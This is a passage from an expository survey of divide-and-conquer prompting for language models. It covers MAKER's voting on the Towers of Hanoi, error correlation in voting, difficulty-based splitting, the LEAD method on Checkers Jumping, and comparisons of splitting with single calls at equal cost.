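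A mistake can also spread further when the program adds one item at a time, because a mistake in the first merge is in the input of the next 62. With halving, a mistake in one half doesn't affect the other until the last merge. Merges at the same level can also run in parallel, so halving takes six rounds instead of 63.

Code can remove most of the difference in accuracy. To sort a list, Chen and colleagues have the model sort short sublists, which an ordinary program then merges, either in pairs or one after another. When the merged list is compared position by position with the correct sorted list, its largest error is no greater than the largest error in any sublist.

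Direct comparisons of even and uneven splits are rarer still than comparisons of piece size. Santos gave one subtask each to two workers and three subtasks to a third. This split was exactly as accurate as the more even split between two workers, but the number of workers also differed, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of evenness alone.

### One step per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a problem as finely as possible with a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading reasoning models at the time could usually solve the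 puzzle with five or six disks, but almost never with many more.

In MAKER, each call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. The program passes that position to the next call. Each move depends on the one before, so the method is sequential, not divide-and-conquer prompting as defined here. But it is the most extreme test of splitting a problem into small pieces, and its error correction would also work with parallel pieces.

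Without correction, the method would almost certainly fail, because a model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts one once it has k more votes than any other.

Let p be the probability that a vote is right, and suppose that all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins by the same margin. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

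1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table applies this to a task of a million steps, with p = 0.99 and independent votes.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the lead k from 3 to 4 takes about one more vote per step and turns a likely failure into a near-certain success. Each further increase in k makes mistakes about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. This works only if the right answer is more likely than its rival, which here means an accuracy above 50% on each piece.

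Before the full run, the researchers estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of moves. The rates stayed about the same as disks were added. Such a fine split works because each move stays equally hard as the whole puzzle gets longer. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, because its price and accuracy gave it the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models they considered. Their estimates suggested that k = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success.

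The run solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake. It took at least three replies per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Most of the cost came from those first three replies, because the number of moves that needed more votes fell quickly with each round. The researchers estimate that using GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Most replies were short, and about one in a thousand of these was wrong, but replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about a tenth of the time. In one long reply, the model misread which disks it could move, found three legal moves when it had been told to expect one, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the token limit. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. The main benefit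 of discarding them was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves.

### Would slightly larger pieces be cheaper?

Meyerson and colleagues also calculate how the cost would change if each call made m moves. If one move costs c, the task has s moves and the required lead is k, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹ × (2p − 1)).

The cost grows exponentially with m, the number of moves per call, because a vote counts only if its whole sequence of moves is right or matches the leading wrong sequence. If each move has a probability p = 0.99 of being right, ten moves per call would cost about 1.1 times as much as one, a hundred 2.7 times, and a thousand about 23,000 times. Splitting the problem into fewer pieces slightly reduces the lead an answer needs to win the vote, which offsets a little of this increase.

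This is a strong argument against very large pieces but a weak one for single moves. The formula assumes that a call for ten moves costs ten times as much as a call for one. In practice, the ten-move call would include the rules and strategy once instead of ten times, and that saving could easily exceed the extra 10%. But the model might be less accurate at each move if it had to make several. These curves come from the formula, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

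The calculation also assumes that replies are long sequences that must match exactly to count as the same vote. When a piece has a short answer, such as a number or a yes, two replies can agree even if their reasoning differs, so the computation required for voting need not rise so steeply.

### Supplied steps and shared mistakes

A short computer program can solve the puzzle used in the million-step run. The researchers accept this but say they wanted to find out how far models can carry out instructions without error, not to solve the puzzle. They also respond to the complaint that few real tasks require a million perfect steps, arguing that some safety-critical systems tolerate no errors and that a strict test exposes rare mistakes an easier one would miss.

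The more serious problem is that the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk, so each call needs little more than careful reading. They supplied the plan deliberately, to separate following a plan from inventing one, so their result doesn't show that a model could split an unfamiliar problem this finely by itself. They say a central question is whether some important problems have no such split, or none that anyone could find in practice.

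As a first step, they used multiplication to test a version in which the model also proposes the splits. The system breaks a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining them, votes on the proposals, and repeats this up to a fixed depth. With GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy rose as the system collected more votes, reaching 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that voting can choose a good split, though the model has surely seen the well-known way to split multiplication in training.

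Voting removes random mistakes but not those that most of the votes share. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) note that majority voting drives the error towards zero if the voters are better than chance and their errors are independent. Their theory of more complex networks doesn't cover correlated mistakes or confidently wrong answers. If a model misreads a position in the same way every time, a larger k only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

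One move in the million-step run came close to this. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but several replies treated the first disk in a list, number 14, as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. The top disk was number 2. The right answer won only after 18 votes, and luck may have helped. The mistaken replies gave the same move but put disk 13 in different places in the list, so the program counted them as different answers and the wrong votes were split.

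The researchers checked for shared mistakes by running the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. This is reassuring but not strong evidence that mistakes are independent. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, independent mistakes would coincide on an average of only about 0.01 moves in a sample that size, and the sample could have missed a few unusually hard moves among a million. In the full run, more moves began with two wrong votes than independence would predict, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them.

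Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, so that the votes are less likely to share a mistake. Neither would help if every wording and every model led to the same misunderstanding. Checking the answer directly with a program is less vulnerable to this problem. In the Towers of Hanoi, for example, a few lines of code could reject any illegal move, such as putting disk 13 on disk 2.

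### Splitting hard problems more than easy ones

Splitting every problem the same way ignores that a one-step sum needs no splitting, while a long calculation may need a lot. *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (Qasim, Zhang and Rehman, 2026) presents CARD, a system that estimates how hard a problem is before deciding whether to split it. A small model, trained on 100,000 annotated problems, predicts 30 features of the question, including how many steps it needs and how likely it is to mislead. CARD combines some of these features into a score from 0 to 10.

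If the score is below 3, the model answers the question without splitting it. Otherwise, the model splits the question into the predicted number of steps, and the program scores each step as well. An easy step gets one attempt, a moderate one gets between five and nine, and a hard one gets ten, from which the program selects the best. The steps run in order and can use earlier results, so this is also a sequential method.

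The table gives accuracy and average tokens per problem for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on two sets of math problems. The fixed split method, RDoLT, always uses three levels.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 87.5% (1,798 tokens) | 84.6% (1,867 tokens) |
| Fixed split | 87.9% (1,987 tokens) | 85.2% (2,156 tokens) |
| Split by predicted difficulty | 89.2% (921 tokens) | 86.8% (1,089 tokens) |

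Accuracy is only about two points higher than with a plain prompt, but the token savings are substantial. Qasim and colleagues report the largest savings on easy problems. On the easiest quarter of GSM8K, their system used 367 tokens per problem, while the fixed split used 1,978. On the hardest quarter, the two used similar amounts.

The accuracy figures for the four quarters are less reliable. They average 86.7% for CARD and 82.1% for the fixed split, but the paper gives overall results of 89.2% and 87.9%. Equal quarters should average to the overall result, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

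Splitting a problem based on a poor estimate of its difficulty can be less accurate than not splitting it at all. When the researchers replaced the trained predictor with a prompt asking for an estimate, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 77.4%, about ten points below the plain prompt. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning about the difficulty, accuracy was 76.1%. With the trained predictor but without its estimate of the number of steps, accuracy was 78.4% and the system used nearly twice as many tokens. The predictor was trained for mathematics, and the researchers expect other subjects to need new features and new annotated examples.

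An earlier method, ADaPT, avoids predicting difficulty by trying a task first and splitting it only if the attempt fails. This avoids unnecessary splitting when the model can already solve the whole problem, but the program needs a reliable way to recognise failure. If code comes with tests, the program can run them, but a wrong answer to a question about a long document is often hard to detect because it can look as plausible as a right one.

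## Why do the gains stop when the pieces are hard?

Splitting a problem improves accuracy only if the model gets nearly every piece right, because small risks of error add up across the pieces. When one piece is too hard for the model, voting among several answers to it can make the result worse, and splitting the problem further may leave the hard part unchanged.

### How accurate must each piece be?

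Suppose a program splits a problem into eight pieces that must all be right, and the merge is right 98% of the time. If each piece is right with probability s and mistakes are independent, the final answer is right with probability

0.98 × s⁸.

| Piece accuracy | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 92% | 50% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 80% | 16% |

If a model answers the whole problem correctly half the time in one call, splitting it into eight pieces is more accurate only if the model gets each piece right more than about 92% of the time. This break-even accuracy rises to about 97% with 20 pieces. With eight pieces and a direct answer that is right 80% of the time, it is 97.5%. The general formula is (d/m)^(1/k), where d is the probability that the direct answer is right, m is the probability that the merge is right, and k is the number of pieces.

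Mistakes on different pieces are rarely independent, and this can raise the chance that all the pieces are right. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives limits on that chance that hold however the mistakes are related. It is at most the accuracy of the least accurate piece, and at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates. For eight pieces at 95%, the range is 60% to 95%, while independence gives 66%. The chance reaches 95% if the model misunderstands 5% of problems, gets every piece of those wrong, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Splitting can therefore still improve accuracy when the average piece accuracy is slightly below break-even. Santos points out that dependence can also lower accuracy, when passing results from one worker to the next introduces new mistakes.

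The calculation also changes if the program can catch mistakes. Santos gives a piece's accuracy after retries as p + (1 − p) × q, where p is its accuracy on the first attempt and q is the share of wrong answers that the program detects and repairs. If p is 80% and the program repairs half the mistakes, piece accuracy rises to 90% and the final answer is right 42% of the time instead of 16%. If the program repairs 90% of the mistakes, the final answer is right 83% of the time.

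More retries can't make up for a check that accepts wrong answers. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program that retries each step until an answer passes a check. Extra attempts make the program less likely to end up with no answer, but the share of wrong answers among those that pass stays the same. To finish N steps with a total risk of failure below δ, that share must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), assuming that later steps can't repair a mistake. For a 90% chance of success, the limit is 1.3% with eight steps and about 0.1% with a hundred.

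### GPT-3 and nested arithmetic

EleutherAI, a research group, gave an early demonstration of these limits when it tested factored cognition on GPT-3, a model from 2020. One task was to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 from the inside out. The depth of an expression is the minimum number of operations that must be done in sequence. GPT-3 either gave the result directly or rewrote the expression after each operation, all in one call.

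| Depth | Direct answer right | Stepwise answer right | Wrong steps | Malformed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% | 59% | 26% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 80% | 46% |

Working in steps was far better than answering directly at every depth, but it quickly became unreliable as depth increased. A deeper expression needs more steps, and each step is harder because the model has to copy a longer expression with more brackets. Many of the malformed replies had unbalanced brackets. EleutherAI counted wrong steps only in well-formed replies and took their rising share as a sign that single steps had become too complex for the model.

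The wrong steps can't have been independent. If four-fifths of steps went wrong at random, GPT-3 would get three in a row right less than 1% of the time, yet it got 17% of the deepest expressions right. Either the mistakes clustered in some replies, or the count includes steps that were wrong only because an earlier step was.

A second task used separate calls and is closer to divide-and-conquer prompting. The prompt defined functions in terms of one another, for example g(x) = 2 × f(x + 1) + 5 × f(x − 3). One call listed the simpler values needed, further calls worked them out, and another call combined them. With one level of functions, this method was right 22% of the time, compared with 2.8% for direct answers. With two levels, the figures were 5.7% and 0.6%, and with three they were 0.9% and 0%. Each function value depends on two values from the level below, so three levels take seven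 evaluations. Errors in the prompt's worked examples may partly explain the low accuracy. One example gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with 44, the correct value.

Working in steps did not make GPT-3 more accurate on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer options each. It scored between 20.8% and 22.5% in three set-ups, and guessing would score 20%. The worked solutions in the prompt often left out key reasoning, such as the fact that distance is speed multiplied by time, so the model had to work it out itself. EleutherAI also suspected that the data contributed to the poor results, because it contained many badly written solutions.

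Whether a piece is hard depends on the model. The Qwen3 model in the CARD experiments is far smaller than GPT-3, but it solved most school mathematics problems without splitting them. Better models have moved the point at which splitting stops helping, but the same calculation applies to pieces that are hard for them.

### Voting when most votes are wrong

Voting made a million-move puzzle solvable because the model was nearly always right about each move. The same formula works against a piece that the model usually gets wrong. If 40% of the votes are right and the program requires a lead of three, the right answer wins with probability

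1 / (1 + (0.6/0.4)³) = 23%.

A lead of five lowers this to 12%, and a lead of ten to 2%.

A single piece that the model gets wrong more often than right can make voting harmful for the whole problem. Take seven pieces that are right 99% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time. With one answer to each, all eight are right 37% of the time. Voting on each piece until one answer leads by three makes the seven easy pieces almost certain to be right, but the chance that all eight are right falls to 23%.

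These figures assume that all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If they are spread over many answers, the right answer can easily win with 40% of the votes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore require only that the right answer is likely to come up and that no wrong answer is more likely.

Wrong votes are less likely to scatter when the model reasons. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the share of hard problems, those on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. So a reasoning model should have fewer pieces that voting can't fix,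 but its wrong votes on those pieces are more likely to agree.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm, using the science questions in GPQA-Diamond and two small models without reasoning training. Voting over 64 answers made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. A higher average would help little if the questions were pieces of one problem that all had to be right. Agreement among the votes didn't reliably show which answers were wrong, either. On the questions where its votes agreed most, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's 28.6%.

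Varying the prompt between votes is one proposed remedy, but *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, found that giving each voter a different strategy didn't work. According to the report, if the average correlation between two attempts' errors is ρ, then N attempts are worth only N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones.

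A good check is more promising than more votes because it can help even when most answers are wrong. Aksu shows that accepting only answers that pass a check multiplies the odds of being right by the share of right answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. If 40% of answers are right, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds rise from 2:3 to 6:1, so about 86% of the accepted answers are right. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise this to about 98%. But it is hard to find checks whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. A model that has misread a question may approve the same misreading when it checks the answer.

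### A step the model can't carry out

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found pieces of this kind in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. The board is a row of cells with n red checkers on the left, n blue checkers on the right and one empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two groups. Checkers move only forwards, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over a single checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 checkers on each side.

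The researchers gave the models the rules and a winning strategy but no tools. In the finest split, each call received only the current board and returned one move and the new board. Like MAKER, this method is sequential. It generally did better than asking for the whole solution at once, or for as many moves as the model could manage before a restart. But GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

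On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, difficulty was very uneven from move to move. Once there were 12 checkers on each side, o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 on each side.

To find out what made these moves hard, Pushkin and Abbé separately tested choosing a move and writing down the board after a given move, with 32 votes on each. Accuracy on the full step was close to accuracy on updating the board alone, so the update limited the model. They call this limit the atomic competence barrier. However many votes the program collects, it can't do better than the model's ability to carry out one move allows.

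The models made simple mistakes. When a move added a red checker to a long run of red ones, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long run of blue ones. Splitting each step further, with one call to choose the move and another to update the board, would not make the update any easier. In the Towers of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes a position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, though they didn't test it. If that worked, the difficulty would come as much from how the prompt describes the board as from the size of the step.

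The finest split also keeps the model from recovering from mistakes. If one call returns a board with a checker missing, the next call continues from that board because it has no history to compare it with. Writing out more moves in one call can prevent the mistake. With 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier and wrote out eight moves in a row.

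The researchers' method, LEAD, uses these longer stretches only where they seem necessary. The program first collects several votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes eight moves from the current board and eight from the previous one. The program discards any sequence that contradicts a move it has already accepted, and counts each remaining sequence's choice for that next move as a vote. It repeats this until one choice leads by three votes.

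The table shows the share of puzzles solved. Voting in the middle column also required a lead of three.

| Model, checkers per side | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
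| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 16 checkers on each side and none with 15. The 16-checker puzzle takes more moves, so the number of moves can't explain the failures, but a few particular boards can.

LEAD got past those boards by making the pieces larger. When the sequences stopped at the move in question instead of continuing past it, o4-mini's success with 13 checkers fell from 76% to 28%. When the program no longer combined sequences from different starting boards, it fell to zero. The extra context raised token use to about 7 million per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

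The method still relies on disagreement among votes to identify hard moves. With 17 checkers, GPT-5.2's votes were often unanimous but wrong, and the researchers had to raise the number of first votes from 17 to 70. They also found that different models mostly struggle with different moves, so mixing models might help, but the researchers leave that for later work.

### What splitting leaves behind

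Some tasks have a part that stays hard however the rest is divided. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) describes a program that edits 3D scenes from typed requests. Nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1, first handled whole requests and identified the right objects between 5% and 68% of the time. When ordinary code identified the objects instead wherever a request was unambiguous, eight of the nine systems scored 91% and the ninth scored 86%.

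Naming an unlabelled shape from its description had no such solution in code. The smallest model scored 67% on it, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 scored 100%. There were only nine shapes, so one answer changes a score by 11 points. In the object-finding task, code found the objects, so the models' even scores don't show that small pieces make a weak model as good as a strong one.

Splitting a factual question into parts often still leaves the model needing facts it doesn't know. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,433 questions that need several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They checked every breakdown by hand, so a bad breakdown couldn't cause a wrong answer. Each call to the model then contained one sub-question, with any earlier answers it needed filled in.

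Asking a sub-question in a separate call doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. Averaged over six question sets, separate calls raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B by 12.1 points over a direct answer and lowered that of GPT-5.1 by 3.7. Listing all the sub-questions in one prompt raised Qwen's accuracy by 11.0 points, so most of its gain didn't depend on separate calls. GPT-5.1 lost accuracy even where it had room to improve, scoring 53.9% directly and 46.1% with separate calls on the hardest set.

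### Wrong pieces do more damage on harder problems

On easy problems, a model may ignore a bad intermediate result, so the break-even calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that one wrong piece ruins the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, replaced one step with a wrong one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong.

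| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Knowledge in many subjects (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma usually continued the school problems as if the wrong step weren't there. The three sets differ in more than difficulty, and the researchers inserted different kinds of mistakes in them, so a comparison within arithmetic is cleaner. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer on 3.9% of the school problems but 64.5% of the harder multistep calculations.

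DeepSeek's model, which had learned to reason from a larger model, resisted the planted mistakes much better than the other two. All three models are small. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, because two people who rechecked 35 of Gemma's wrong answers in that category judged that the model had ignored the planted step in 40% of them.

In these tests the model still had the original problem in its context and could work around the mistake. A merge call that receives only partial answers has less information for correcting one. In the 2023 experiments with an Anthropic model, planted mistakes changed the final answer much more often when the model had answered sub-questions in isolation than when it had written a chain of thought. So as problems get harder, the model gets more pieces wrong and the merge is less likely to correct them.

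### Finding the weak part

Hard pieces, a poor merge and a bad split can all produce the same low score. Two tests help to tell them apart. The first runs each piece alone, with correct inputs, and grades the answer. The second gives the merge step correct answers to all the pieces and measures how often it still fails. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) describes earlier studies of image questions that similarly supplied correct intermediate results, to separate failures to perceive the images from failures to combine the information in them.

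Suppose that a system with eight pieces is right half the time. These invented figures show three ways in which that could happen.

| Pieces alone | Merge with correct pieces | Expected result | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 98% | 50% | The pieces are too hard |
| 99% | 54% | 50% | The merge fails, or the pieces leave out something it needs |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | Real runs differ from the tests |

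If the merge fails even though each piece was answered correctly, those answers may not be enough to work out the result. For example, the second-smallest number in a list can't always be found from the second-smallest number in each chunk. A better merge prompt won't help in such cases.

When both tests go well but the system still fails, the calls in real runs are probably getting worse inputs than the test calls, such as badly worded sub-questions or wrong answers from earlier steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that a model trained to perfect accuracy on single tasks can still fail on a combined one, because the combination can create situations that the single tasks never included. Taking the test pieces from real runs is safer.

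Averaging over the pieces can hide the few that matter, as it would have in Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé sampled each move 50 times, which shows where the model fails and whether voting could help. If the right answer to a piece is the most common one, more votes should correct the errors. If a wrong answer is more common, the piece needs a different prompt, more context, a stronger model or ordinary code.

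The fact-checking experiment on Twitter rumours included a version of the merge test, in which the model was given human verdicts on every claim. The model still misjudged many whole rumours, so better verdicts alone would not have made that system reliable.

*Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) looks for the weak part of a system that turns questions into database queries. The system splits a question, writes a query for each part and combines the queries into one. On 100 questions about American bridges, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time when it wrote the query directly and 86% when the system split most of the questions. On the 20 hardest questions, accuracy was 80% with direct queries and 70% with the system. Human reviewers judged 96.9% of the sub-questions valid, so bad splitting was not the main cause of the drop.

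At least some of the mistakes came from the merge. One question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's national rank by average bridge age. The sub-questions were right, but the combined query selected the 15 states first and then ranked them only against each other. The reviewers graded the sub-questions but not the queries written for them, so it's unknown how many of the other failures came from errors in the pieces. Giving the merge step a correct query for every sub-question would show how many did.

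## Does the gain survive at equal cost, and with models that already reason?

On short questions that need several facts or steps, splitting has generally not beaten a single call with the same reasoning budget. The clearest gain at similar cost is on long lists of words, with a 2024 model. Splitting has helped reasoning models with research that has several separate parts and with long, dense documents, but usually by using more tokens.

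### What would a fair comparison look like?

Splitting usually costs more because every call repeats the instructions, and often the source text too. Suppose a model checks ten claims against an article of 2,000 tokens and writes 500 tokens of reasoning about each. A single call reads about 2,000 tokens and writes 5,000, while ten calls write the same amount but read 20,000. If a written token costs five times as much as one the model reads, splitting costs about 1.7 times as much, not counting the calls that split the problem and merge the answers. The extra money would pay for 3,600 more tokens of reasoning in the single call.

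In a fair test, both methods have the same budget, and the single prompt's share can go to either longer reasoning or several complete answers and a vote. Both methods use the same model and tools, and the token count includes splitting and merging. The test also reports how many tokens each method used, because a model may stop well short of its token limit.

The result can depend on what the researchers hold equal. Matching reasoning tokens leaves out the input that is repeated across the pieces. Matching price favours a system that gives its pieces to a cheaper model. Matching waiting time favours splitting over one long chain of thought, because the pieces can be worked on in parallel, but complete answers for a vote can also be generated in parallel.

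Cost per agent can also be misleading, because the user pays for the whole team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens that teams of AI agents used to develop applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the teams grew.

### Six methods with one small model

In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported cost but did not hold it equal. They ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each benchmark with six methods. Direct answers, chains of thought and plan-and-solve, in which the model writes a plan and then follows it, each use one call. The other three methods use several. In ReAct, the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Plan-and-execute lists all the subtasks first and then works through them in order, and its graph version runs independent subtasks in parallel.

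| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Story, 5 facts | Story, 10 facts | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 17.1 | 83.6 | 46.5 | 51.4 | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Chain of thought | 93.5 | 50.1 | 86.2 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 63.2 | 65.7 |
| Plan-and-solve | 92.1 | 49.4 | 84.5 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 62.1 | 64.7 |
| ReAct | 91.6 | 44.7 | 89.9 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 67.3 |
| Plan-and-execute | 92.5 | 52.1 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 67.8 |
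| Graph version | 90.8 | 48.0 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 69.4 |

MATH contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, HumanEval tests writing short programs, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from different passages. The stories must include the answers to five or ten trivia questions.

The graph version has the best average, but only because of the stories, which count twice in it. Without them, a chain of thought averages 73.2 and the graph version 72.1. Even on the stories, working on pieces in parallel wasn't essential, since ReAct works one step at a time and scored almost as well with ten facts.

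The graph version used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. On the five-fact stories, plan-and-execute used about ten times as many as the single-call method that used the most. The researchers didn't test a chain of thought with four times the tokens. Voting would probably have helped on the mathematics, but it is harder to apply to stories, because no two are the same and something would have to judge which is best. On the ten-fact stories, writing out the reasoning did no better than answering directly, so a longer chain of thought might not have closed the gap there.

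In a second test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded GPT-4o-mini's answers out of ten. The graph version scored highest on writing (8.53, against 8.28 for direct answers) and role-play. Chain of thought scored highest on reasoning, mathematics and code (6.76 on code, against 4.87 for the graph version).

The researchers also tested whether a stronger model is more useful for splitting the problem or for answering the pieces. On MATH, they tried all nine pairings of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Using a larger model to answer the pieces raised accuracy much more than using one to make the split, and using a larger model for both did little better than using it for the pieces alone. Reasoning models answered the pieces better than non-reasoning models at every size, but the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote more unusable plans than its non-reasoning counterpart.

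Based on these results, Liu and colleagues recommend a chain of thought for mathematics, ReAct for code and the graph version for writing. For methods that use several calls, they recommend a strong model to solve the pieces and a model that can follow basic instructions to split the problem. The advice on code has the weakest support, because ReAct won on HumanEval but lost to a chain of thought in the graded test.

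They also built a system in which the model picks a method, answers, and rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, up to three times. Single-call methods produced about 85% of its final answers. On HumanEval and HotpotQA, the system came close to the best method's score with about a quarter of the average token use.

Both the choice of starting method and the confidence check mattered. On HumanEval, the full system scored 88.6% with 846 tokens per problem. When it started from a random method, it scored 87.2% with 2,782 tokens. Without the confidence check, it scored 86.0% with 753 tokens. So for this small model, most problems didn't need separate calls, and trying the methods that use fewer tokens first avoided most of the token use.

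### Where splitting overtakes voting

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) compares splitting with unsplit methods that were given a similar amount of computation. The tests used Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024 that was not trained to reason at length. In one task, the model had to join the letters at a given position in each word of a list. In the other, it had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list.

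Their method is recursive, but the model decides when a problem is simple enough to answer without another split. A part can refer to another part's answer, which the program fills in once it is available. The competing methods sampled several complete answers, and the model chose the most consistent one.

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Competing method | Length at which splitting overtakes it |
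|---|---|---|---|
| Join letters | Same task | Least-to-most with voting | Between 20 and 50 words |
| Join letters | Other tasks | Chain of thought with voting | Between 10 and 20 words |
| Lengths, then reverse | Other tasks | Chain of thought with voting | Between 5 and 7 words |

Each score is an average over 100 problems. Splitting brought no benefit on lists shorter than these. The first two rows differ in their examples, wording and competing method, so they don't show which difference moved the crossing point.

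Splitting also took less time than voting, even without running the pieces in parallel. One reason may be that some chains of thought grow faster than the problem. If a model takes one letter from each of 50 words and writes out the whole string so far after each word, it writes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 letters. With five chains of ten words, it writes 275 letters, plus 50 for the merge. The researchers acknowledge that a single chain without voting would still have been faster than the vote.

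*D-CORE* (2026) describes a similar saving with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on a test of tool use. The model wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning about a whole request, but only 799 in total about its three subtasks, and their combined results were correct. This is one example, in which the researchers replaced the request with the subtasks by hand, and the total excludes the tokens needed to split the request.

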